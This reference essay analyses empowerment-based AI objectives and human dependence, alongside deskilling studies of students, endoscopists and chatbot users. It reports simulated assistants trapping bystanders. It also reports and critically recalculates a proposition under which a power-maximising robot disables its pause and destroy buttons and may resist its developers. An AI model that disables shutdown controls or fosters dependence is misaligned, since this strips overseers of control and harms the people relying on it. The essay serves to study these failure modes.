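The recorded behaviour is more persuasive than the middling percentages. One empowerment assistant, which could push boxes but not pull them, pushed them towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. Another arranged boxes to form a narrow gap and stayed inside it. *When Empowerment Disempowers*, an earlier version of the paper, tested four objectives in a hand-built layout, including Du and colleagues' variance measure. Under all four, the assistant blocked the bystander's hallway with a box.

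Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They compared it with the user-only assistant in 106 layouts where that assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of these layouts and did not change significantly in the rest. The user's reward fell.

In Emerson's theory, harming a bystander can make the user more dependent if the bystander was one of her alternatives. Suppose the importer's assistant reserves every early inspection slot at the port so that her goods never wait. A local customs broker can no longer get slots for his clients and closes down. The importer never used the broker, but he could have cleared her shipments if the assistant had stopped working. Her measured power has gone up, but because she has lost an alternative, Emerson would expect her dependence on the operator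 to rise, much as the playmate's did when the other child found a new friend.

This is an inference from the theory, and Disempower-Grid did not test it. Its bystander never helps the user, so the user loses no alternative when the assistant traps the bystander.

### Tests that remove the assistant

Only the simulated Lunar Lander pilots have published scores both with and without an empowerment-trained assistant.

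| Test | User | Did the researchers measure performance without the assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, blocks | Simulated | No, though blocks on every side would have trapped the user |
| Du and colleagues, Lunar Lander | Simulated pilots | Yes, but the pilots' skills were fixed |
| Du and colleagues, Lunar Lander | 20 people | No reported score before, no test afterwards |
| Myers and colleagues, blocks and Overcooked | Simulated | No, only with a random assistant or other trained ones |
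| Ellis and colleagues, programming problems | Language models | No |
| Ellis and colleagues, user study | 18 people | 25 minutes alone beforehand with no reported score, no test afterwards |
| Yang and colleagues, Disempower-Grid | Simulated | No, only with a random assistant |

Yang and colleagues' empowerment score comes closer to fallback power than this table suggests. Their program calculates it by fixing the user's first move and then simulating three steps in which all the other agents, including the assistant, move at random. The trained assistant can raise the score by clearing a box away beforehand, because the box stays where it was moved. It gets no credit for being willing to hold a gate open during those three steps. Under Myers and colleagues' definition, which uses the assistant's actual policy, it would get full credit for reliably holding the gate open. Training on these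 two versions of empowerment could therefore produce assistants with very different effects on dependence. Yang and colleagues' score still differs from fallback power, because the simulated assistant acts randomly rather than being absent, and three steps are too few for anyone to lose a skill.

Researchers could adapt Disempower-Grid to test the worry about bystanders. They would let the bystander open a gate for the user on request, so that the user has two possible helpers. After training the assistant on the user's empowerment alone, they would stop each run partway through, remove the assistant and leave everything else in place. They would then count the places the user could still reach with the bystander's help.

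In a hypothetical grid, the user can reach eight cells with the assistant's help, or four with only the bystander's. Trapping the bystander would let her reach a ninth cell with the assistant, but leave her unable to move without it. Her empowerment with the assistant would rise from 3 bits to 3.17, while her fallback empowerment, without the assistant, would fall from 2 bits to 0. The assistant's objective would favour trapping the bystander because it leaves out fallback empowerment. Repeating the experiment with a bystander who cannot open gates would show whether the user's fallback empowerment fell because she lost a helper or for another reason, such as badly placed boxes. If it stayed the same in both versions, the worry would have little support, at least on these grids.

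Measuring how an assistant affects its users' skills requires tests with people. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies, with 139 and 111 participants, of how well people solved game-based problems after AI help had ended. Participants did better alone when the assistant had explained the current state of the problem, and worse when it had only supplied the next move. These are correlations, and people who were already struggling may have asked for more moves. Still, they give a reason to test whether Empower, which supplies the next piece of code whenever it can predict it, weakens its users' ability to code alone.

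A suitable trial would randomly assign programmers to Empower, an ordinary assistant or no assistant. Everyone would solve a new problem alone before the trial and another afterwards. The group without an assistant would show how much people improve through practice, so researchers could tell whether programmers with an assistant improved but learned less than they would have without one.

The trial would also have to last long enough. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an adviser that can only talk. Let ε be the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. It changes from one round to the next according to

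new ε = (1 − δ) × old ε + η × (1 − old ε)

where η is how strongly a message builds reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades. With illustrative values of η = 0.1 and δ = 0.02, someone who starts with no reliance follows the advice about 60% of the time after ten rounds. Oberman's adviser earns reward from the person's approval in each round, and building up reliance pays off only if the relationship lasts long enough. In one worked example, the best policy for the adviser never builds reliance in sessions of fifteen rounds, but does so in sessions of sixteen.

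## An objective that rewards human power, and its effect on reliance and shutdown

Assistants trained on empowerment earn reward for the information that a person's actions carry. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) proposed rewarding an AI system for the goals that people could attain. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) revised the theory and examined what such a system, which they call the robot, would do about a button that pauses it. Its decision depends partly on the person's withdrawal gap, which is the power she would lose during the pause.

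### From possible goals to a long-term score

The robot doesn't try to find out what a person actually wants. It works from a list of goals that she might have, where each goal is a set of states of the world that would satisfy it. It also has a model of how she would behave while pursuing each goal, including her habits and mistakes. Her *goal-attainment capability*, C, is the chance that she would reach a goal, reduced for delay:

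C = 1 if the present state satisfies the goal

C = γₕ × (average C one step later) if it does not

C is 0 if she cannot reach the goal. With a discount γₕ of 0.9, a goal she is certain to reach in three steps has a C of 0.9³, or 0.73. The average accounts for the robot's behaviour, so a goal she could reach only with the robot's help counts in full.

*Individual power*, I, combines her capabilities for all the goals on the list:

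I = log₂ (sum of C^ζ over all possible goals)

A person who can choose among k goals and be sure of getting the one she picks has log₂ k bits of power, the same as empowerment with k certain outcomes. The exponent ζ must be greater than 1 so that reliable options count for more than unreliable ones. Two certain goals give 1 bit. Four goals that each succeed half the time would also give 1 bit if ζ were 1, but they give 0 bits at ζ = 2, the value that Heitzig and Potham favour.

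The robot then combines the power of everyone in its model:

P = −log₂ (sum of 2^(−ξI) over all people)

The parameter ξ sets how strongly the score protects people with little power. If ξ = 1 and two people have 1 bit of power each, P is 0. If one of them drops to 0 bits, that person alone contributes 1 to the sum, and P stays below 0 however much the other gains. The score therefore rewards the robot for protecting everyone it counts, unlike the objectives of the assistants that trapped bystanders in Disempower-Grid.

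The last step combines present and future:

L = −log₂ (expected sum of γᵣᵗ × 2^(−ηP) over all future steps t)

Here γᵣ is the robot's discount, and η sets how strongly its objective penalizes uneven power over time. The full formula also raises the sum to the power ρ, which controls aversion to uncertainty, but Proposition 10, the result about the pause button, uses ρ = 1. With only one person, P equals ξI, so each step adds 2^(−ξηI) to the sum, and a smaller sum is better. At ξ = η = 1, having 3 bits in each of two months adds 1/8 + 1/8, or 0.25, before discounting. Having the same total split as 5 bits one month and 1 bit the next adds 1/32 + 1/2, or 0.53. The robot will therefore give up considerable extra power to avoid a short period of very low power. Heitzig and Potham intended this aversion to protect against disempowerment, but it also penalizes a pause heavily.

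The robot maximises L only "softly". It chooses better-scoring actions more often, but not always, in case the score has missed something important.

### How the score differs from empowerment

For a single choice in which every outcome is a possible goal, Heitzig and Potham prove that individual power is at least as high as empowerment if ζ = 1 and the person is fully rational. For example, the lamp that does the opposite of its switch one time in ten gives 0.53 bits of empowerment. Whether the person wants light or darkness, they get it with probability 0.9, so individual power is log₂ 1.8, or 0.85 bits, at ζ = 1. At ζ = 2, it falls to 0.70 bits.

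The two measures differ much more when many of a person's options are useless to her. In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' example, empowerment is higher with seven irrelevant switches than with controls for four goals, but individual power is higher with the controls because the switches don't let her attain any of the goals.

Individual power can also fall when a person gets more options than she can handle. Heitzig and Potham model someone who is more likely to pick the option she wants than any other single option, but who makes more mistakes as the menu grows. Under their formula, with ζ = 2 and a rationality parameter of 3, her power is highest, at 2.4 bits, when she has about 19 options. With 100 options, her power is only 1.5 bits, although her empowerment is 6.6 bits.

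A person's mistakes also give the robot a reason to ask for confirmation. Suppose she gives the wrong answer one time in ten and slightly prefers quick results (γₕ = 0.99). Her capability is 0.891 if the robot acts on her first command, 0.964 if it asks her to confirm once and 0.958 if it asks twice, so it asks once. A robot maximising empowerment would ignore possible mistakes, so it would have no reason to ask.

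These improvements depend on a good list of goals and a good model of the person. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, including Heitzig, warn that a robot maximising individual power can manipulate the choice of goals. They do not claim the measure is a safe objective on its own.

Like empowerment, individual power doesn't record who makes a goal attainable. L also leaves out the robot's own power. Heitzig and Potham give an example in which a robot opens a series of boxes full of switches that each control one aspect of the world. Fewer than half of the switches in each box have labels that a person can read. The robot gives her those and keeps the rest, since she couldn't use them and handing them over would delay the next box. If each box held ten switches and she could read the labels on four, after five boxes she would have 20 switches and the robot would have 30. She would still need the robot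 to open the next box. Heitzig and Potham call this "inadvertent power seeking" and consider it debatable whether that is a problem when the person gains power too.

### A person who expects the worst

How a person uses a robot depends on what she expects it to do. In the 2025 version, the robot assumes she expects it to take the worst action that it has not ruled out through a binding commitment. Heitzig and Potham say they made this assumption to give the robot an incentive to make commitments, not because it is realistic.

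In their example, the robot can do task A or task B, and the person, who wants one of them, has two buttons. If the robot has made no commitment, she expects either button to get her the wrong task, so she presses one at random. Even if the robot secretly plans to respond to the buttons, she gets what she wants only half the time, and at ζ = 2 her power is log₂ (2 × 0.25), or −1 bit. If the robot does A whichever button she presses, the outcome is certain and her power is 0 bits. If it commits to doing A for one button and B for the other, a fully rational person has 1 bit of power. The robot therefore has a reason to label its buttons and follow the labels.

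The human's pessimism affects only how the robot expects her to behave. To calculate her power, the robot combines this behaviour with the policy it will actually follow. The objective therefore fully counts help that the robot intends to provide, and doesn't penalise the robot if she would be helpless without it. A customer who expected the worst from her supplier might find a second one, but in this model the human's caution leads the robot to make promises, which give her less reason to look for help elsewhere.

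A binding promise would still prevent the robot from threatening to withhold its help, though not the operator from switching it off.

In the 2026 version, Heitzig and Potham replace the worst-case assumption with a more general model of human behaviour. They still find that a robot does at least as well by committing in advance to the policy it would have followed anyway, because a rational person can then take that policy into account when planning.

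The 2025 paper also reports an experiment in a small gridworld, where a locked door separated a simulated person from her goal. The robot was not given the goal, so it treated every open cell as a possible goal. It first learned how the person would move toward each cell, then learned its own policy from how its actions affected her power. In all five training runs, each with a different random seed, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of her way.

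This shows that the objective can lead a robot to take several steps to help a person without knowing the person's goal, at least on one map. It is poor evidence about dependence because the benefit would remain after the robot was gone, as with the moved blocks in *AvE*. A harder test would use a door that swings shut, to see whether the robot wedges it open or stands there holding it.

### When the robot refuses a pause

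In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) describes the problem as designing an agent that shuts down on request, doesn't try to prevent the request and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The paper discusses the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proof that, under six assumptions, an agent that would rather stay on will reliably prevent people from pressing its shutdown button. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the results of its choices and not about having tampered with the button.

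Heitzig and Potham's robot has a reason to leave its pause button working, even though a pause would reduce its help. Being able to pause the robot is one of the person's possible goals, so a working button adds to her power. In Proposition 10, Heitzig and Potham weigh this gain against the help she would lose.

The model has one person, who can attain various goals with or without the robot. She has power y while the robot is active and a smaller power x while it is not. She has a pause button, which stops and restarts the robot, and a destroy button, which is final. An active robot can disable either button. Each working button adds 1 to her power, as long as the robot exists.

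| State of the robot | Person's power |
|---|---|
| Active, both buttons disabled | y |
| Active, only the pause button working | y + 1 |
| Active, both buttons working | y + 2 |
| Paused, only the pause button working | x + 1 |
| Paused, both buttons working | x + 2 |
| Destroyed | x |

At each step, the robot expects her to pause it with probability p and destroy it with probability q, if the buttons work. During a pause, p is also the probability that she leaves the robot off for another step. According to the proposition, the robot will disable the destroy button for most combinations of these numbers. It will leave the pause button working unless p, q or the gap y − x is too large.

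Heitzig and Potham calculate the long-term score for each choice of buttons. If x and y are both large, their approximation is that allowing a pause beats disabling both buttons only if

pγ(y − x) < 1

where γ is the robot's discount. The left side is roughly the power that the person loses to pauses, averaged over time, and the 1 on the right is the power she gains from having the button. A larger withdrawal gap therefore makes the robot less willing to accept a pause. If y − x doubles, the highest acceptable p halves.

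With y = 100, x = 90 and γ = 0.99, the limit on p is about 1 in 10 by the approximation and near 1 in 11 in Heitzig and Potham's simulation. If p is below the limit and q is not negligible, the robot allows pauses but not destruction. If p is above the limit, the robot disables both buttons.

The robot leaves the pause button working because the button adds to the goals she can achieve, not because the robot defers to her judgement. If the list of goals did not include pausing, the button would add nothing to her power. The robot would disable the button whenever it expected her to press it and believed she was better off with the robot's help.

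### Bits or numbers of goals?

The proof appears to use the wrong formula in one place. Under the definitions, a person with y bits of power contributes 2^(αy) to the sum at each step, where α = −ξη, but the proof uses y^α. At α = −1, going from 10 bits to 11 halves 2^(αy) but reduces y^α by only about 9%.

This error may have come from the 2025 supplement, where x and y were numbers of goals and y^α was correct. The 2026 paper measures power in bits but seems to have kept the old expression.

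The following correction is this reference's own calculation. It keeps the proof's assumptions about what the person and the robot do, changes only the scoring, and sets ξ = η = 1. Allowing a pause is then better than disabling both buttons if

(1 − γp) × 2^(−(y+1)) + γp × 2^(−(x+1)) < 2^(−y)

Multiplying both sides by 2^(y+1) and rearranging gives

γp × (2^(y−x) − 1) < 1

With y = 100, x = 90 and γ = 0.99, p must be below 1/(0.99 × 1,023), or about 1 in 1,000. Solving the proof's original equations exactly at α = −1 gives a limit of 0.092, which matches the paper's 1 in 11, so the change in scoring accounts for the whole difference between the two limits. With η = 1.1, the value in the gridworld experiment, the corrected limit would be stricter, at about 1 in 1,800.

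| Withdrawal gap, y − x | Highest p, paper's approximation | Highest p, corrected scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | No limit | No limit |
| 2 bits | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| 5 bits | 0.20 | 0.033 |
| 10 bits | 0.10 | 0.001 |

The correction doesn't change the direction of the proposition, but reliance becomes a reason to refuse a pause much sooner. When the gap is 1 bit or less, the button is worth at least as much as the help, so the robot always allows a pause. Beyond that, each extra bit roughly halves the acceptable p. A gap of 10 bits is admittedly enormous, since the robot would be multiplying the person's attainable goals by about a thousand.

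The result is even worse for the destroy button. If the person almost never pauses the robot, then under the original equations the robot leaves this button working as long as the chance of destruction is below about 1 in 1,200 per step. With the corrected scoring, the chance must be below about 1 in 400,000.

People who rely heavily on a system may also be reluctant to stop it themselves. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that an organisation that keeps the legal authority and physical access needed to stop an AI system can still find it hard to do so because it has no workable alternative. In the model, such reluctance would lower p. The robot might then leave the pause button working because the person depended on the robot too much to press it, so a working button would be weak evidence that she had any real control.

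### Planning for the robot's absence

In a short appendix, Heitzig and Potham suggest two changes that could reduce dependence. One is to have the robot assume that at each step it may stop working, temporarily or permanently. The assumed failure rate should be greater than 1 − γᵣ, which is 1% per step when γᵣ = 0.99. The robot would then have to consider what people could do without it.

The importer's example shows why this might work. If she kept her own tools, she had 4 bits of empowerment with the assistant and 2 without it. If the assistant replaced her tools, she had 5 bits with it and 0 without it. Keeping her tools gave her a higher average once the assistant was absent more than a third of the time.

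If a failure is permanent, a low failure rate is enough. With a failure rate of f per step, the discounted share of the future without the robot is

a = γf / (1 − γ + γf)

At γ = 0.99, this share reaches a third when f is about 0.5% and almost exactly half when f is 1%, the suggested minimum. At that minimum, the robot gives about as much weight to the person's fallback power as to her power with help.

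L itself is more cautious than a simple average because it penalises low power so heavily. With ξ = η = 1, the 4-and-2 option wins once the robot expects to be absent for more than 4% of the discounted future. A permanent failure rate of about 1 in 2,400 per step is enough for that. (Both calculations ignore the effect that a possible failure would have on goals that take several steps to reach.)

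This change works mainly by discouraging dependence before it develops. If the person already depends on the robot, allowing for permanent failure hardly affects its decision about the pause button, because she would lose its help after a failure whichever setting it had chosen. With a gap of 10 bits and a failure rate of 1%, the limit on p stays at about 1 in 1,000. The robot would need some way to rebuild her fallback power, such as teaching her the skills she has lost.

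The other change is to have the robot assume that it may become corrupt and try to minimise human power. When the uncorrupted robot calculates its score, it would take into account the damage its corrupt successor could do.

That could give the robot a reason to keep a stop button that the successor couldn't disable. But an active robot can disable the buttons in Proposition 10 unless the person presses one first. Heitzig and Potham don't repeat the proposition with either change, so the effect on shutdown is uncertain. The robot might protect people from a corrupt successor by building a tamper-proof button, or merely by making itself less useful.

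### Does refusing a pause increase human power?

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their robot may sometimes refuse a pause or widen the gap in power between people and AI systems. They argue that it would do so only when this increases aggregate human power as measured by L, so these effects aren't clearly undesirable.

This defence has some force. A patient on a ventilator may be better off if a nurse can't pause it by accident. Thorstad likewise points out that the desirable shutdown behaviour may depend on the circumstances, and confines the problem to cases where an agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe.

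But L can rise because the robot has made a person more dependent and then taken away her means of stopping it. Suppose the robot decides whether to replace her tools and whether to leave the pause button working, and she would pause it with probability 0.1 per step. The table gives this reference's calculation for ξ = η = 1 and γ = 0.99, with each score converted to the constant number of bits that would give the same L.

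| Robot's choice | Score if the robot never fails | Score with a 1% chance of permanent failure per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps her tools (4 bits with help, 2 without), pause allowed | 4.62 | 2.79 |
| Keeps her tools, pause disabled | 4.00 | 2.68 |
| Replaces her tools (5 bits with help, 0 without), pause allowed | 3.98 | 0.92 |
| Replaces her tools, pause disabled | 5.00 | 0.96 |

If the robot assumes that it will never fail, it scores highest by both replacing her tools and disabling the pause button. Either change alone raises the score only slightly, if at all, and can lower it. Once the robot has replaced her tools, pauses lower the score so much that it does better by preventing them, and preventing them removes the main disadvantage of replacing her tools.

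The defence is literally true here, because her measured power goes up. But she can no longer stop the robot, and if it failed she would have nothing to fall back on. Soft maximisation doesn't solve this, because with the setting from the gridworld experiment, a robot choosing once among these four options would still pick the highest-scoring one about 75% of the time.

Allowing for failure reverses the result. At a failure rate of 1%, the robot keeps her tools and leaves the pause button working. Heitzig and Potham present this change as an optional "tweak", but in this example the objective protects her only if it includes the change.

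The defence also assumes that the robot correctly estimates how much it helps. Proposition 10 assumes that the person has more power while the robot is active, but one important reason to pause a robot is that it may be doing harm without detecting it. If its advice were steadily ruining her business while its model predicted more options, disabling the button would raise the robot's calculated L but lower her actual power. Heitzig and Potham recognise the danger of such "wishful thinking" and call for independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach.

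Another problem arises when the person who relies on the robot is not the one who wants to stop it. Suppose that a user has 5 bits with the robot and 0 without, and an engineer at the operator has 10 bits whether or not it is running. With ξ = η = 1 and γ = 0.99 as before, the robot tolerates a pause probability of up to about 3% per step if the user holds the pause button. If the engineer holds it, the limit falls to about 0.05%, because an extra bit adds little to P for somebody who already has ten. An objective that favours people with little power could therefore make the robot resist its own developers, and its reason to resist would grow stronger as its users depended on it more.

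## Students, doctors and chatbot users when the assistant is taken away

Most of the experiments so far used simulated people, who cannot forget how to do something or grow fond of a particular assistant. Researchers have also compared what real people can do with and without AI help. Two episodes, in August 2025 and June 2026, show what happened when companies withdrew popular AI models that customers were using.

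Losing an assistant can hurt for different reasons. The importer might have lost the skill of writing letters in Portuguese. She might find no comparable assistant from another company. Or she might find one but still want the original because she has become attached to it.

These problems often occur together but affect the operator's power differently. Suppose she has lost her Portuguese, but a dozen companies sell equally good assistants and she could switch in an afternoon. She needs an assistant, but no single company can demand much from her. Her own skill was one alternative to the operator, so losing it strengthens the operator only if her other alternatives are missing or expensive. A shortage of other providers directly reduces availability in Emerson's sense. Attachment raises her investment in something that only one provider can supply.

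### Practising mathematics with a chatbot

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand high school students access to AI tutors, then took the tutors away. *PNAS* published the study in 2025. According to the psychology news site PsyPost, the experiment took place at a large school in Turkey in autumn 2023. It ran for four 90-minute sessions in about fifty classrooms, from ninth to eleventh grade.

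Some students practised with GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which had added instructions meant to protect learning. A control group practised without AI. All then took an exam without AI or any other resources. Each column of the table is scaled so that the control group's average grade is 100.

| Group | Practice grade | Exam grade without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 100 |
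| GPT Base | 148 | 83 |
| GPT Tutor | 227 | About 100 |

The GPT Base students did much better than the control group during practice, when they had the chatbot, and worse on the exam, when they didn't. Bastani and colleagues explain that students tried to use the plain chatbot as a "crutch" during practice. Practice and exam grades come from different tests, so the difference between them is not a withdrawal gap. But random assignment makes it likely that the plain chatbot caused the lower exam grades.

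The GPT Tutor results are more encouraging. Students who used it had the highest practice grades, more than double the control group's, and their exam grades were about the same as the control group's. The tutor did not make students better at working alone, but it gave more help than the plain chatbot and did less harm to independent performance. In the importer's example, the assistant could offer more help only by using money that had paid for her own tools. At least in the tutor's case, better design avoided this conflict between help and independence.

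The 17% shortfall is also better described as missed learning than as lost skill. It is measured against students who practised without AI, so the GPT Base students may still have known more after the lessons than before. And the study covers only a few lessons at one school, with an AI model from 2023.

Later evidence on students is mixed. The education think tank FutureEd describes a June 2026 working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, as part of a growing body of evidence that students use AI to skip the thinking that leads to learning. But undergraduates in another experiment learned more about an unfamiliar topic when they could use AI, and they kept this advantage a week later in a test without AI. Those students used AI more often to explain difficult ideas than to draft their text, which may explain some of the difference.

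None of this shows that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has power over the students. An exam takes away every chatbot, along with the textbook and help from classmates. A student who could not solve the problems alone might do just as well with a competitor's chatbot as with ChatGPT, and would then have little reason to give in to a demand from OpenAI.

### Colonoscopies on days without AI

Doctors who already have a skill are a better test of whether AI can erode it. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen. The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

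Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using an AI system in late 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on or off. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 procedures after the introduction to give the doctors time to get used to the system.

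The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years' experience. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The decline remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

In the later period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the 734 examinations where the system was on. The withdrawal gap was therefore about 3 points, half the apparent fall in unaided performance, so a hospital that calculated only the gap would have missed the other half. The AI-assisted rate was also no higher than the doctors' earlier rate without AI. If the figures are right, the doctors lost fallback ability without gaining anything while the system was on, whereas the importer gained 16 more countries.

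There are good reasons to doubt that AI caused all of the decline, or even most of it. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the heavier workload may have left doctors more tired or with less time for each patient. Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits instead.

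Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge the workload problem and several others. The two centres with the highest initial detection rates had the largest declines, which could partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which might have shown whether they were rushing. The average number of advanced adenomas found per procedure hardly changed. The researchers assume that doctors who get used to AI support become less motivated and less focused when it is off. That explanation is still plausible, but the study cannot separate this effect from the others.

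A Norwegian trial with a different design found no clear decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 procedures between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Seven had performed between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and six had performed more. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

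| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish study, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4%, during the months of AI use |
| Norwegian trial, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2%, after AI was gone |
| Norwegian trial, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3%, after AI was gone |

The Norwegian percentages count procedures that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so they are not directly comparable with the Polish ones. The less experienced doctors improved while they had AI. Their final rate was higher than their first, but the difference almost disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor performed each procedure. The experienced doctors' results did not change significantly at any stage.

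The Norwegian result does not rule out harm. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval for the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed ran from 24% lower to 12% higher than before, so a moderate decline is still possible. Some of the less experienced doctors performed very few procedures in the last phase, including one who did only 14. Trainees also normally get better with practice. Their last phase came on average 17 months after their first, so the lack of improvement might mean that they learned less than they would have without AI. Testing this would require a control group that never used AI.

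Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. If doctors relax their attention because they expect help, their unaided performance might recover soon after the help ends for good. Their relaxed attention would still put patients at risk on days when a system fails, but the long-term loss of fallback power would be much smaller.

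Other evidence suggests the harm may not last. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and co-workers in which detection rates without AI did not fall after a centre adopted it. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls that result a reassuring signal, although doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence that clinicians lost skill after exposure to AI.

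Even if the Polish doctors lost skill, their hospitals would not necessarily depend on the company that supplied their system. The Polish centres used a product from Olympus, and the Norwegian clinics used one from Medtronic that works with most endoscopy equipment. Pedersen and colleagues cite a comparison that found only minor differences between manufacturers' systems. A hospital whose doctors had become worse at working alone would need a detection system more than before, so the manufacturers as a group would gain power over it. A single manufacturer would gain much less, unless the others left the market or agreed to raise prices together.

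### Reliance in conversations with Claude

The studies of students and doctors measured performance, while *Who's in Charge?* looked for signs of reliance in what people wrote to an assistant. Most of its data came from 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai in one week of December 2025. The paper focused mainly on *situational disempowerment*, and defined a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

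A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers rated each conversation's *potential* to distort beliefs, value judgments or actions. One Claude model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and a more capable one rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The researchers also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make disempowerment more likely, including reliance and attachment.

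On the reliance scale, "none" means the person uses AI as one resource among many and functions normally without it. Someone with mild reliance may check it habitually or feel uncomfortable without it. Someone with moderate reliance has difficulty functioning without AI, and someone with severe reliance cannot function without it. In the most serious cases, people asked whether to shower or eat first.

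Anthropic gives approximate rates in its summary of the research.

| What the conversation showed | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Potential to distort value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential to distort actions | 1 in 50 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Reliance on AI | 1 in 150 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Attachment to AI | 1 in 150 | 1 in 1,200 |

Severe reliance was rare, at one in 2,500 conversations, but that would still be 40,000 conversations a day at the researchers' illustrative volume of 100 million. One very reliant person might account for many of these conversations. The ratings are also approximate. More than 95% fell within one level of a human's rating, but this is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels.

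The researchers measured approval in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more approval than average. Approval fell below average when users appeared to have acted against their values or accepted a value judgment that wasn't their own, and these users often expressed regret. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. Training an assistant on immediate approval could therefore reward some conversations that users would later regret and others that they would never recognise as harmful.

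### Why these ratings do not measure Emerson's dependence

The reliance scale rates how someone would manage without AI, which seems close to Emerson's idea, but it covers AI in general rather than a particular assistant. Two people might both write that they cannot get through the day without Claude. One could switch to another chatbot and feel better by the evening, while the other has tried the alternatives and found them useless. Both conversations would be rated severe, although Anthropic could demand much more from the second person.

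The study includes some information about users' alternatives to the assistant. Among 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe reliance, about a quarter showed a collapsed support system, meaning that other sources of help were absent, estranged or rejected. Most of the others showed partial support. This is useful evidence about friends, family and therapists, but not about whether another company's assistant would have been an adequate substitute.

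The scale can also miss strong dependence. The importer might write only short, businesslike messages about customs forms. Her conversations would probably be screened out as technical or rated "none", even if she would have to close her business without the assistant. Software development made up about 40% of the sampled conversations and had a very low rate of disempowerment potential, but some of the programmers in those conversations may have built their whole working routine around one company's model.

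The researchers exclude most lost skills from their definition of disempowerment. They argue that someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS has lost a skill without becoming disempowered. This is reasonable if the question is whether the traveller's actions match their values. In Emerson's terms, though, the traveller now depends more on whoever operates the satellites. That dependence is weaker if the receiver can also use another country's system, but a conversation with the traveller would not reveal this fact about providers.

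A high approval rating does not measure motivational investment either. It shows that somebody liked a conversation, and they give up nothing by saying so. Measuring motivational investment in Emerson's sense requires knowing how much users would give up to keep the assistant. The two withdrawals of service offer a little evidence on this, because some users had to decide what to do when a model they used was gone.

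### When ChatGPT users lost GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other older models from ChatGPT. Many users protested online. Some complained about disrupted work, while others missed GPT-4o's warmer tone and wrote about it as a lost friend. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that paying subscribers would get GPT-4o back, and the company restored it within days. Altman wrote that people's attachment to particular models seemed stronger than their attachment to earlier technologies, and that suddenly removing models people relied on for work had been a mistake.

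These users had plenty of substitutes in the ordinary sense. They still had ChatGPT, now with a model better at most tasks, and could turn to Claude or Google's Gemini. Developers could still use GPT-4o itself through OpenAI's programming interface. A count of what users could accomplish, whichever model they used, would have changed little and might have gone up. The loss would show up in empowerment or POWER only if the analyst recorded which model had produced an answer, just as the builder's second lender added to his empowerment only when the description included the lender's name.

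Other chatbots could answer the same questions as GPT-4o, but they were poor alternatives for people attached to that model, which only OpenAI could supply. In laboratory experiments on exchange, people similarly stayed loyal to a partner when others offered equally good terms.

*Who's in Charge?* found more extreme cases of such attachment, mostly to the AI system itself and less often to characters that users had invented. People most often treated the assistant as a substitute therapist or a romantic partner. Some wrote "memory files" to preserve its identity between conversations. Such a file might make it easier to recreate the relationship with another company's model, which would make the user less dependent on the original provider, but only if the user accepted the copy.

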